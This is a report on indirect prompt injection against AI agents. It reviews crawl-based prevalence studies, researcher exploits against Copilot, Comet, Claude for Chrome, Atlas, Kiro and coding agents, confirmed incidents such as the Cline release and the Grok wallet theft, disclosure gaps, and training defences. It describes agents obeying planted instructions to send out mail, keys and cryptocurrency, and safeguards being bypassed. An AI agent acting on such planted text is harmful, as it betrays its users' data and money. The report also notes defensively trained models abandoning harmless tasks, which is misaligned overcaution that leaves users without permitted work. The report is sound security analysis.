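Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that opt out of crawling, so it contains little social media. Others had already seen planted instructions on social media, which Google said it was reserving for a separate study. A crawl also can't reach private email, shared documents or company chat, where an agent with connected accounts does much of its reading. An attacker who wants a particular company's data can send it a single email and leave nothing on the web for a crawler to find.

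Crawlers miss some planted instructions, even on public pages. A site's operator can show the instructions only to certain AI agents and send everyone else a clean page. A script can also assemble the text after the page has loaded, as Unit 42 saw on the ad-review page, so the archived copy may not include it.

Other instructions are in places that web crawls don't cover. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Cloudflare found that some of the small programs it runs for customers contained text meant to mislead the AI that checks them for abuse. Cloudflare could see the text because it hosts the programs.

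Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their list of known phrases may miss instructions that are implicit, disguised, new or not in English, and because they did not look at text inside images. A request that reads like an ordinary step in a task, such as paying for a licence, need not contain any suspicious phrase.

These gaps also bias estimates of attackers' skill, because crude instructions with well-known wording are easier to find than careful ones aimed at a particular agent. Google found few advanced attacks, which is good evidence that nobody was spreading the published methods widely across the open web up to February 2026, but only weak evidence about attacks on particular people or companies.

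## What have researchers shown against products in use?

Researchers have hijacked agents made by Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Amazon, often using only an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. They worked on their own accounts and test systems, and neither they nor the makers have reported any victims of the flaws described here. The findings show what a competent attacker could have obtained and how each company responded to the reports.

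The table lists the flaws in roughly the order the makers learned of them. In the last column, "none known" means the maker has said it knows of no exploitation, and "none reported" means only that nobody has published a case.

| Product | Surface | What an attacker could have obtained | What the user had to do | Reported | Fixed | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email and office | Sensitive mail | Click a link | February 2024 | July 2024 | None reported |
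| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email and office | Confidential mail and files | Ask Copilot a work question | January 2025 | May 2025 | None known |
| Comet, before launch | Browser | Gmail contents | Ask for a page summary | April 2025 | Before launch, according to Perplexity | Not yet released |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | Connected apps | Sensitive mail | Run a task on the mailbox | June 2025 | August 2025, later bypassed | None reported |
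| Comet | Browser | The user's Perplexity account | Ask for a page summary | 25 July 2025 | First fix 27 July, still incomplete after 20 August | None reported |
| Claude Code Security Review | Coding | Access keys | Let the tool review a proposed change | October 2025 | Guidance changed | None reported |
| Comet | Browser | Local files, password vault | Ask the agent to accept an invitation | 22 October 2025 | 23 January 2026, again in February | None reported |
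| Claude for Chrome | Browser | Control of the assistant | Visit a web page | 26 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | None reported |
| Claude for Chrome | Browser | Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and X accounts | Ask for an inbox summary | December 2025 | Not by August 2026 | None reported |
| Copilot Studio | Company-built agents | Sensitive information | Nothing | By January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | None known |
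| ChatGPT Atlas | Browser | Messages and purchases in the user's name | Ask for a routine task | January 2026 | Not before it closed | None reported |
| Claude for Chrome | Browser | Gmail, a recent document, calendar | Have a malicious extension installed; approve the task, unless approvals are off | 21 May 2026 | Not by 14 July 2026 | None reported |
| AWS Kiro | Coding | Control of programs on the developer's computer | Let the agent read a web page | By July 2026 | Version 0.11.130 | None reported |

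### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding what it finds to the prompt. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case in *EchoLeak*. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If the user later asked Copilot about their work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, Copilot could send confidential details to the attacker while answering. The only visible sign might have been an image that failed to load.

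Microsoft already had three safeguards: a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of sites from which the chat window could load content. Aim Security got past all three. The multiple layers did not help much because each had a gap and the researchers had time to look for it.

Microsoft completed its fix in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of security flaws. Reddy and Gujral conclude that fixing it before then prevented harm. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

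*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, from February 2024. An email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and place it in a link, and the data left if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but six months later Aim Security achieved much the same result without the click. Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included removing certain links and images from incoming content. Such changes block routes for data to leave, but they don't stop Copilot from following instructions in an email.

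A later flaw affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* reports that Capsule Security found the flaw and Microsoft deployed a patch on 15 January 2026. Microsoft's ratings, given in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), show that an attacker needed no account and no action by a user. Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the official record, places it in a category for programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in a command. This category, like the comparison with SQL injection, fits language models poorly.

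### Comet, before and after launch

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before releasing it. In the April 2025 audit, the testers built several web pages that made Comet's assistant send them the user's Gmail contents. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. One of these attacks stopped working after the testers made a trivial correction to its text, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the next one will fail. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) quotes Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, saying the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

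On 25 July, the month Comet launched, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported that a Reddit comment could make Comet hand over the user's Perplexity account. Again, the user only had to ask for a summary. The assistant then read a login code from the user's Gmail and posted it where the attacker could see it. Perplexity may well have closed the exact routes that Trail of Bits had found, but a page summary could still expose the user's email to an attacker.

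According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Perplexity made a first fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete a day later. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, so Brave published the details on 20 August. After publication, further tests showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

PPC Land reported that Brave notified Perplexity of a second finding on 2 October and published it on 21 October. This time the instructions were in screenshots that contained text too faint for people to notice. Another company, ActiveFence, published its own findings on Comet that month. According to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), Perplexity reassessed the flaw and raised its classification only after publication.

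Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, then showed that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer. If the user had the password manager 1Password installed and unlocked in the browser, the attacker could take over the whole vault. Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* dates Zenity's report to 22 October 2025 and Perplexity's fix to 23 January 2026. 1Password also published an advisory and added protective settings.

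Perplexity's fix was a stronger type of defence than a filter because it blocked the agent from opening local files, whatever the model decided. Zenity still got around the block twice, because Perplexity had not covered every way of referring to a file (Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*). Such a block can hold against any wording of a planted instruction, but only if it covers every route to what it protects.

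### Five browsers at once

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading the contents of another, so a malicious page can't read a mailbox open in the next tab. An agent that works across the user's signed-in sites weakens this protection, because it can read the malicious page and then open the mailbox itself. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains how each tool given to such an agent can carry data between places that browsers were designed to separate.

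At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Edge with Copilot. Its researchers used one email and a request to summarise the inbox to get Claude to give them the user's Gmail contents and full access to the user's Google Drive. They then took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. A comment on X made Atlas send phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts. Atlas also arranged an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker, using another company's AI assistant to complete the purchase because OpenAI had barred Atlas from doing so.

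Other attacks reached programs running on the user's computer. Comet had no barrier against this, while Gemini and Edge had barriers that Zenity quickly got around. In one case the attacker gained full control of the computer.

Some makers issued patches and others said the behaviour was intended, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Anthropic classed the reports on Claude as "informative", which in bug-reporting programmes means useful but not in need of an immediate fix. OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. Neither company had patched the flaws by August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. OpenAI closed Atlas within days of the talk.

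In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) agrees with the makers that the causes are "design choices, not vulnerabilities". He means this as a criticism, because in his view the makers deliberately gave up decades of browser security, but a company can use the same description to justify closing a report. Either way, a full fix would mean removing some of what the agent can do, such as acting on one signed-in site because of something it read on another.

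### Tools and coding agents

Agents also read text from their tools, including a short description of each tool supplied by its maker. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, by rawveg, starts from an attack on the Model Context Protocol that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. Instructions in a malicious tool's description could make an agent misuse another, trusted tool, and Invariant Labs used this to obtain a user's WhatsApp message history. The user had to install the malicious tool but had little reason to read its description. No single company could fix this, because the agent, the protocol and the tools can all come from different makers.

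Coding agents routinely read text from strangers. The security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University attacked three agents that work on GitHub, the main site for sharing code: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. They planted instructions in proposed code changes, problem reports and comments, and obtained access keys the agents could reach. GitHub had added three safeguards around its agent to prevent such theft, and Guan got past all of them.

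The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the companies responded. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4. It paid Guan $100 and updated the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first called the finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March. The article says Google did not disclose its payment, but Guan's post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, gives it as $1,337. None of the companies issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

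### July 2026

Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days that July. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists more cases from the month and says attackers always got in through content the agent read, "not code the attacker ran". This is true of some of the cases, but not of the two best-documented attacks on Claude and ChatGPT.

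Manifold Security found that a malicious browser extension could fake a click and start one of nine fixed tasks in Claude for Chrome, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The extension had to be installed on the user's computer and able to run code on Anthropic's website. The user still had to approve the task, unless they had switched approvals off. The flaw is in the software around the model, so it would remain even if the model ignored every planted instruction.

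Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which the company LayerX had reported in April under the name ClaudeBleed. Anthropic said the earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix", but by 9 June it had marked its internal report as resolved. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight releases later, and found the flaw still there.

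Manifold also found that a web address could start Claude with approvals switched off. Anthropic declined to treat this as a flaw because only its own extension can produce that address, and only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That is reasonable for now, and Manifold agrees that an attacker can't currently use the address from outside. But another mistake in the extension could let an attacker use it, and Claude would then act without asking the user for approval.

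The ChatGPT case was a new form of an old web attack, in which a link makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. One click created an agent under an employee's account, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. The agent inherited the employee's connections to other apps, skipped the usual approvals and checked the attacker's inbox for new instructions every five minutes.

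Two coding products had flaws that attackers could exploit through outside content. Hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change its own settings and start a program the attacker controlled. Amazon fixed the flaw, which received a CVE number on 22 July. Researchers also found two flaws in the coding tool Cursor that let planted instructions run an attacker's code without a click. Both had severity scores of 9.8. Adversa AI reported a separate one-click flaw that still worked in Cursor version 3.9.8.

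In October, Zenity reported that an attacker who hijacked one public agent on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore platform could take over every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The agents' default permissions were so broad that the attacker could read private conversations and steal stored credentials (ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026)).

### Quick fixes and lasting ones

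Microsoft took about five months to fix the 2024 Copilot flaw and about four to fix EchoLeak. OpenAI took about two months to address ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out sensitive mail. Perplexity took 93 days to issue its first fix for the calendar attack. For ordinary software, these times would be a fair measure of how well a company responds.

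The time a company takes to release a fix can mislead for agents, because some of the fastest fixes did not last. Perplexity released a fix in two days, but it failed the next day. Anthropic released a patch for ClaudeBleed nine days after LayerX's report, but LayerX said it solved only part of the problem (LatestLY). OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak blocked the reported attack, but the security company Radware revived the attack "with modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*. OpenAI patched the new version, ZombieAgent, on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

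One quick fix appears to have removed the cause of the flaw it addressed. In December 2025, the company Koi reported that a website could pass instructions to Claude for Chrome as though the user had typed them, because the extension trusted too wide a range of web addresses. Anthropic released a fix after 20 days that replaced this with a strict check (VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*). The flaw was an ordinary programming error, which programmers know how to correct. LayerX's later attack used a different weakness, in which the extension trusted Anthropic's website without checking which program was running there.

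Each fix described here blocked a route by which data could leave, a type of file the agent could open or a particular form of attack. These fixes are worthwhile because they make an attacker's work harder, but none removed the model's tendency to follow instructions in outside content. Customers told that a prompt injection flaw has been "fixed" have reason to ask what the agent can no longer do, because a fix that stops only the reported attack may soon fail against a variant.

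These cases are not a random sample. Researchers tend to publish attacks that worked, and most of those cited here sell security products or, in Brave's case, a competing browser. The cases therefore can't show which maker's agents are safest. Anthropic and Perplexity appear often, which may partly reflect how much attention researchers have paid to their browsers.

### What disclosure leaves out

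Normally a researcher reports a flaw privately, the maker fixes it, and the two then publish the details. A CVE number lets security teams check whether they have the affected version and lets scanning software find it automatically. Many agent flaws do not fit this routine well. A researcher can check that a maker has blocked one attack, but a reworded version may still work, so it is hard to know when it is safe to publish. Brave waited until Comet seemed fixed before publishing, but it was not. Zenity waited at least six months for fixes to Atlas and Claude, then published without them.

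A missing CVE number does the most harm when customers run the software themselves. For example, a company that kept running an old version of Claude Code Security Review would get no warning from its vulnerability scanner. The Hacker News found neither a CVE number nor an advisory for the Claude for Chrome flaws, even though users could have protected themselves by turning approvals back on and removing suspicious extensions.

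The Next Web argues that makers stay silent partly because there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. This is plausible, because it is often unclear whether the fault lies in the model, the software around it or the product's basic idea. But Microsoft issued CVE numbers for EchoLeak and Copilot Studio, and the flaws in Kiro and Cursor have them too, so the existing system can handle prompt injection when a maker accepts that there is a flaw. Microsoft can assign numbers for its own products, which makes the process easier but leaves much of the decision to the company whose reputation is at stake.

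Severity scores are also an uncertain guide. Manifold scored its Claude finding 7.7 with approvals on and 9.6 with them off, so the danger depends on a setting each user controls. Anthropic rated Guan's finding 9.4, close to the top of the scale, but paid only $100 for it.

Customers often can't check whether anyone has used a flaw against them. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's monitoring could have missed it. Only OpenAI would have had the records needed to look for victims.

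## Which attacks on real users have been confirmed?

By early December 2026, two cases had met the test for a confirmed incident, which requires a real attacker, a real victim and reliable documentation. One led to an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline. In the other, the attacker took at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. A theft from 14 other wallets two weeks later may be a third case.

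Nobody seems to have documented an attack that hijacked a browsing agent or an email assistant and harmed its user, although researchers have demonstrated many such hijackings.

| Case | Target | Loss | Number affected | Who confirmed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Users of Amazon's coding assistant | None | None | Amazon | Excluded: the attacker's code never ran |
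| Cline, January–February 2026 | Cline and people installing its command-line tool | A publishing key; users got an unwanted program | About 4,000 downloads | Cline and an outside investigator | Confirmed |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | A wallet tied to Grok's X account | $155,000–200,000 in tokens, 80% returned | One wallet | The wallet provider's developer | Confirmed |
| Bankr wallets, May 2026 | Bankr users | Amount not established | 14 wallets | Bankr, for the theft only | Possible |
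| Fake software licences, July 2026 | Coding agents | No payment traced to an agent | None known | Nobody | Excluded: no known victim |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Agents using its command-line tool | None known | None known | Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the instructions | Excluded: no known hijacking |

### The Cline release

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues, or problem reports, filed on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on its server. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this effectively let every GitHub user run commands there.

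On 28 January, an attacker filed an issue with a planted instruction in its title, then closed it about five minutes later and changed the title. The issue is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from a public archive and reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) that the agent obeyed the instruction and ran the attacker's code. The agent had few permissions and could not change Cline's code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that builds Cline's nightly releases. Through those files, the attacker could reach the keys Cline uses to publish its software.

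On 17 February, someone used one of these keys to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent. The release was available for about eight hours. Cline checked every release since December against its source code, found no other tampering and reported no theft of user data.

About 4,000 downloads took place in those eight hours, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). This count doesn't support the title's figure of 4,000 machines, because automated systems often download the same package many times. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026)).

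The attacker got in through the planted instruction, but ordinary failures let them reach users' computers. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January. He tried three more times over the next five weeks and got no answer. Meanwhile, the attacker apparently found his method in a test repository that Khan had left public. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. It then tried to replace its keys but deleted the wrong one, and the exposed key kept working for another eight days. Cline could have prevented the tampered release by acting on Khan's first report within three weeks, or by deleting the right key on 9 February.

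Together, the two accounts are strong evidence that the injection led to the release, though neither proves the whole sequence alone. Cline confirmed that someone had misused an exposed key, but described the injection only as something an attacker "could" do. Bargury found the planted instruction but could not recover the attacker's scripts, which would show more directly how the key was stolen. Cline also credits Khan with spotting signs of compromise in its nightly releases, which fits Bargury's reconstruction.

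Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. The same account had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic set up for such people. The attacker still installed a program on strangers' computers without permission, so the case counts as an attack on real users. Cline rated its severity as low, and Bargury rated it as high as possible. Both ratings make sense if Cline was judging what the attacker did and Bargury was judging what the attacker could have done, which was to send malware to everyone who installed the tool that morning.

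### Grok's wallet

Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, trades and sends cryptocurrency when users ask it to in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had one. Whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026). Nobody at xAI, Grok's maker, administered Grok's wallet (BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*).

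In early May, an attacker sent Grok an encoded message on X. Grok reportedly decoded it in a public reply that read as an order for Bankrbot to send the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. Bankrbot sent them. A membership token in Grok's wallet, reportedly a gift from the attacker, had already expanded the range of transfers the wallet could make.

Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said 80% of the funds had come back. Based on CryptoSlate's valuation, that leaves $31,000 to $40,000 missing.

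This theft also depended on a mistake by Bankrbot's developers, who left out a safeguard when they rewrote the agent. An earlier version ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one AI from passing instructions to another. The developers have since added a stronger block. Bankr also lets account owners stop it from acting on X replies, but no one can change that setting for a wallet without an administrator.

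This case fits the definition less clearly than Cline's. The attacker wrote to Grok directly, and asking a chatbot to decode a message is normal. The injection came one step later, when Bankrbot read the attacker's order in Grok's output and treated it as the wallet owner's. The wallet also belonged to a chatbot's account rather than to a person who had entrusted savings to an assistant. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) lists holders of the DRB token among those harmed, perhaps because the recipient reportedly sold the stolen tokens soon afterwards.

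Even so, the evidence is good, because the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain and 0xDeployer confirmed that the missing safeguard had let Grok's reply be treated as an order. The attacker deleted the original message, so published accounts of its contents are second-hand.

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It paused transactions and promised to reimburse all losses, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. The announcement gave no cause. Yu Xian, who founded the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. He found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker (MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026)). Some of that money may not have come from Bankr, so the figure is a poor measure of the loss.

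If he is right, Bankr's stronger block failed within about two weeks. But this was an outside expert's early view, and stolen keys or an ordinary software flaw could also have given someone access to 14 wallets.

### Cases that fail the test

In July 2025, an attacker used an access token to add code containing a malicious prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon unknowingly shipped the code in version 1.84.0. It was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, reported that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that it changed nothing in customers' systems. The attack resembles an injection in its use of a malicious prompt, but the attacker got in with a credential, not through something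 an agent read, and no agent obeyed the prompt. The case is still worrying because users were protected by the attacker's own error.

The fake software licences that Zscaler found in July 2026 are not a confirmed attack on real users' agents either. The security company Rescana described "confirmed cryptocurrency payments" to the scammers, but nobody has traced any of those payments to an agent.

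The most recent case came to light in the first week of December 2026. A developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool sometimes returned a long text addressed to AI agents instead of a normal answer. It contained requests for the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company admitted on 2 December that it had sent the text, called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. The company said a high rate of requests had triggered the text, but the developer also got it in reply to a single request.

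The developer handed over nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data. Its admission makes the planted text unusually well documented, but no hijacking has been confirmed. The text came through the official tool of a supplier the user had chosen, so keeping the agent away from unfamiliar websites would not have helped.

No documented case seems to involve an attacker hijacking a self-hosted personal agent and harming its owner. In the Cline case, OpenClaw was only the program that the tampered release installed. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. These endanger people who add tools to their agents. But anyone who installs a malicious tool is already running the attacker's software,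 so the attacker may not need to plant instructions in a web page or email.

More than 90 organisations fell victim to prompt injection in 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* (2026), an automated summary that cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike. The summary doesn't explain how the prompts reached the victims' AI tools. Malware already on a computer can send prompts to the AI tools installed there, which would be a break-in that uses AI rather than a hijacking through outside content. The summary also places the May 2026 theft from Grok's wallet under a headline about 2025. Some of the 90 may be real incidents, but none can be counted as confirmed attacks through outside content without evidence of how the prompts arrived.

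### Attacks carried out with agents

Reports of a different kind of attack, in which criminals use their own agents to break into other people's systems, increased in autumn 2026. In September, one attacker used a team of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026)). In December, Perplexity blocked an agent trying to obtain the company's Amazon cloud credentials, and related attacks succeeded at two other companies (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026)).

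These attacks have real victims, but they involve misuse of AI rather than injection. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen access keys for AI services. Bitsight also reported a 67% rise in chatter about AI agents, which can be mistaken for interest in hijacking them.

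### What criminals are selling

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* gives better evidence of interest in injection. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found tools for indirect prompt injection advertised on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain planted instructions. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online adverts, so an agent could encounter them on a site whose operator had no part in the attack.

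The calendar tool may be the most worrying, because some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. An agent summarising the user's week could then read the planted instruction without the user having opened anything. In Proofpoint's example, the instruction also includes deleting the evidence afterwards.

Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that one of the PDF methods would work as its maker intends. The adverts show that people are building these tools and offering them for sale, but not that anyone has bought one or used it successfully. The price of $150 a month may also be a sign that the tools don't work reliably, since someone who could reliably empty company mailboxes could probably earn far more by doing so.

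*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and the other August 2026 reports of this trend relay Proofpoint's findings, so they add no independent evidence.

A Russia-aligned hacking group has also used planted text in a real operation, putting a prompt in a malicious script to disrupt AI tools that analyse code (The Hacker News, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis*, 2026). The group wanted to hide malware from defenders, much as the scam page found by Unit 42 was meant to get past an AI ad reviewer. In both cases the attackers used injection to protect an older kind of crime. This may be an easier first use of injection than stealing from an agent's user, because the attacker only has to confuse the AI, not make it carry out a series of actions.

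### What the databases record

Public incident databases depend heavily on publicity, so an attack that no journalist or company writes about will not appear in them. The AI Incident Database's entry on the theft from Grok's wallet rests on two reports, one from the news site Dexerto and one from Giskard, an AI security company. The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news stories automatically, and its entry on the same theft, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. These databases are useful for finding cases, but two entries on the same theft do not mean that it was investigated twice.

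Academic reviews have a different gap. Chu searched four scholarly databases and kept 116 of 1,634 records. With a couple of exceptions, this method left out makers' advisories, conference talks and testing teams' reports, where a hijacking would probably appear first. Chu cited the espionage campaign and a disclosed flaw in Claude's browser extension as evidence that attackers were actively exploiting these weaknesses, but the campaign was misuse and the flaw is not a confirmed hijacking.

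### Why is the list so short?

Perhaps few criminals have tried. Scans of the public web found few instructions that would harm an agent's user. The scans didn't cover private email, but Proofpoint can see a good deal of it and had not observed regular or large-scale use of emails with hidden instructions. It also described most reporting on injection as research and speculation, which is an unusually modest assessment for a company that sells protection. The scans and Proofpoint's observations mostly predate the rapid growth in agent use since the summer, and neither would reveal a careful attack on one company.

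Criminals may also have had little to gain. Proofpoint speculates that they see no reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Usage figures support this. Only 4% to 5% of US adults had tried an autonomous AI system by March 2026, so an attacker who emailed 1,000 of them at random would have reached 40 or 50 people who had tried one, and fewer still with an agent connected to their mailbox, while a fake invoice could have worked on any of the 1,000. Criminals will have more to gain as more people let agents buy things and make payments. The theft from Grok's wallet shows that one message can steal a six-figure sum when an agent controls money and has no spending limit.

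Defences are part of the reason so few attacks on real users have been confirmed, but it is hard to say how large a part. Both confirmed attacks reached agents that lacked an obvious protection. Cline let strangers write to an agent that could run commands, and Bankr had dropped its block on Grok. We would expect this if defences elsewhere were stopping cruder attacks. But researchers have repeatedly got past the safeguards in leading products, so defences can't fully explain why skilled attackers have so few recorded victims. Makers could help measure this by publishing how many real attacks they block.

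Victims may not know they were attacked. Outsiders could find traces of the two confirmed cases on GitHub and on a blockchain, but a hijacked email assistant may leave traces only in the user's account and the maker's records. Even in the Cline case, 20 days passed between the planted instruction and the tampered release, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could have kept the key and waited longer. The list of confirmed cases is therefore skewed towards public or clumsy attacks, and it would miss the quiet data theft shown in many demonstrations.

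Makers can also keep quiet about attacks. Amazon's first response to the attack on its coding assistant was opaque, according to BeyondMachines, and the story became widely known because the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media. Cline and Bankr published their own accounts, but by then anyone could see the tampered release and the missing tokens. The makers of three coding agents paid researchers for reporting flaws but issued no public advisories. These cases show that the public can't rely on makers to announce a hijacking that harmed a customer, though they don't show that any maker has concealed one.

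The evidence is strongest for two explanations of why so few attacks have been confirmed, which are that attempts are rare and that victims can't tell they were attacked. If attempts have been rare, the true number of victims is small and will probably rise as criminal tools improve and more people use agents. If victims can't tell, there may already be many more of them than the record shows. Agent makers are in the best position to find out, because they can search their own logs for actions that came from a planted instruction rather than from the user. None seems to have published the results of such a search.

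## Can models and filters learn to ignore planted instructions?

Models and filters can learn to ignore most planted instructions that resemble their training examples. They do much worse against an attacker who keeps rewriting an instruction until a version works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 defences they tested, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

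Developers mainly use four defences of this kind. None of them limits what the agent can do, so they offer no protection once the model follows a planted instruction.

| Defence | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack examples | Practice tasks with planted instructions in them | A retrained model | The model may abandon harmless tasks |
| Instruction ranking | Practice conversations in which sources conflict | A model that tends to follow the higher-ranked source | Unclear |
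| Content marking | Outside content | The same content with marks or reminders around it | Usually few lost tasks |
| Input classifier | Outside content | A verdict, with flagged content usually removed | False alarms and missing information |

### Training the model

To train a model on attack examples, developers first build simulated tasks in which a tool result contains a planted instruction. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that, for earlier defences, developers mostly used templates or wrote the instructions by hand rather than searching for the ones the model was most likely to follow.

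He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two ways of training on such examples. In the first, the developer records what the model does when the planted instruction is absent, then trains it to do the same when the instruction is present. In the second, the model attempts the task itself and receives a reward of

U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if it finishes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Otherwise each is 0. The model therefore earns a reward only if it does what the user wanted and nothing the attacker wanted.

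Both methods can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. He and colleagues trained two small open models and tested them on 97 tasks, with no attacks, from AgentDojo, a public test bed that simulates banking, travel, office and chat work. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of the tasks before training. It completed 15% or 16% after learning to copy recorded actions, depending on which attacks it had trained on, and 26% or 30% after training with rewards. Qwen3-4B lost less, falling from 62% to about 50% after copying recorded actions and to between 55% and 61% after training with rewards.

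The models had probably learned to stop whenever a document contained something phrased as a command, as many harmless documents do. The reward formula does little to correct this, because an agent that ignores the attack but abandons the task scores zero, the same as a hijacked one. But training doesn't always make models complete fewer tasks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Meta SecAlign completed 73% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for the model its developers started from.

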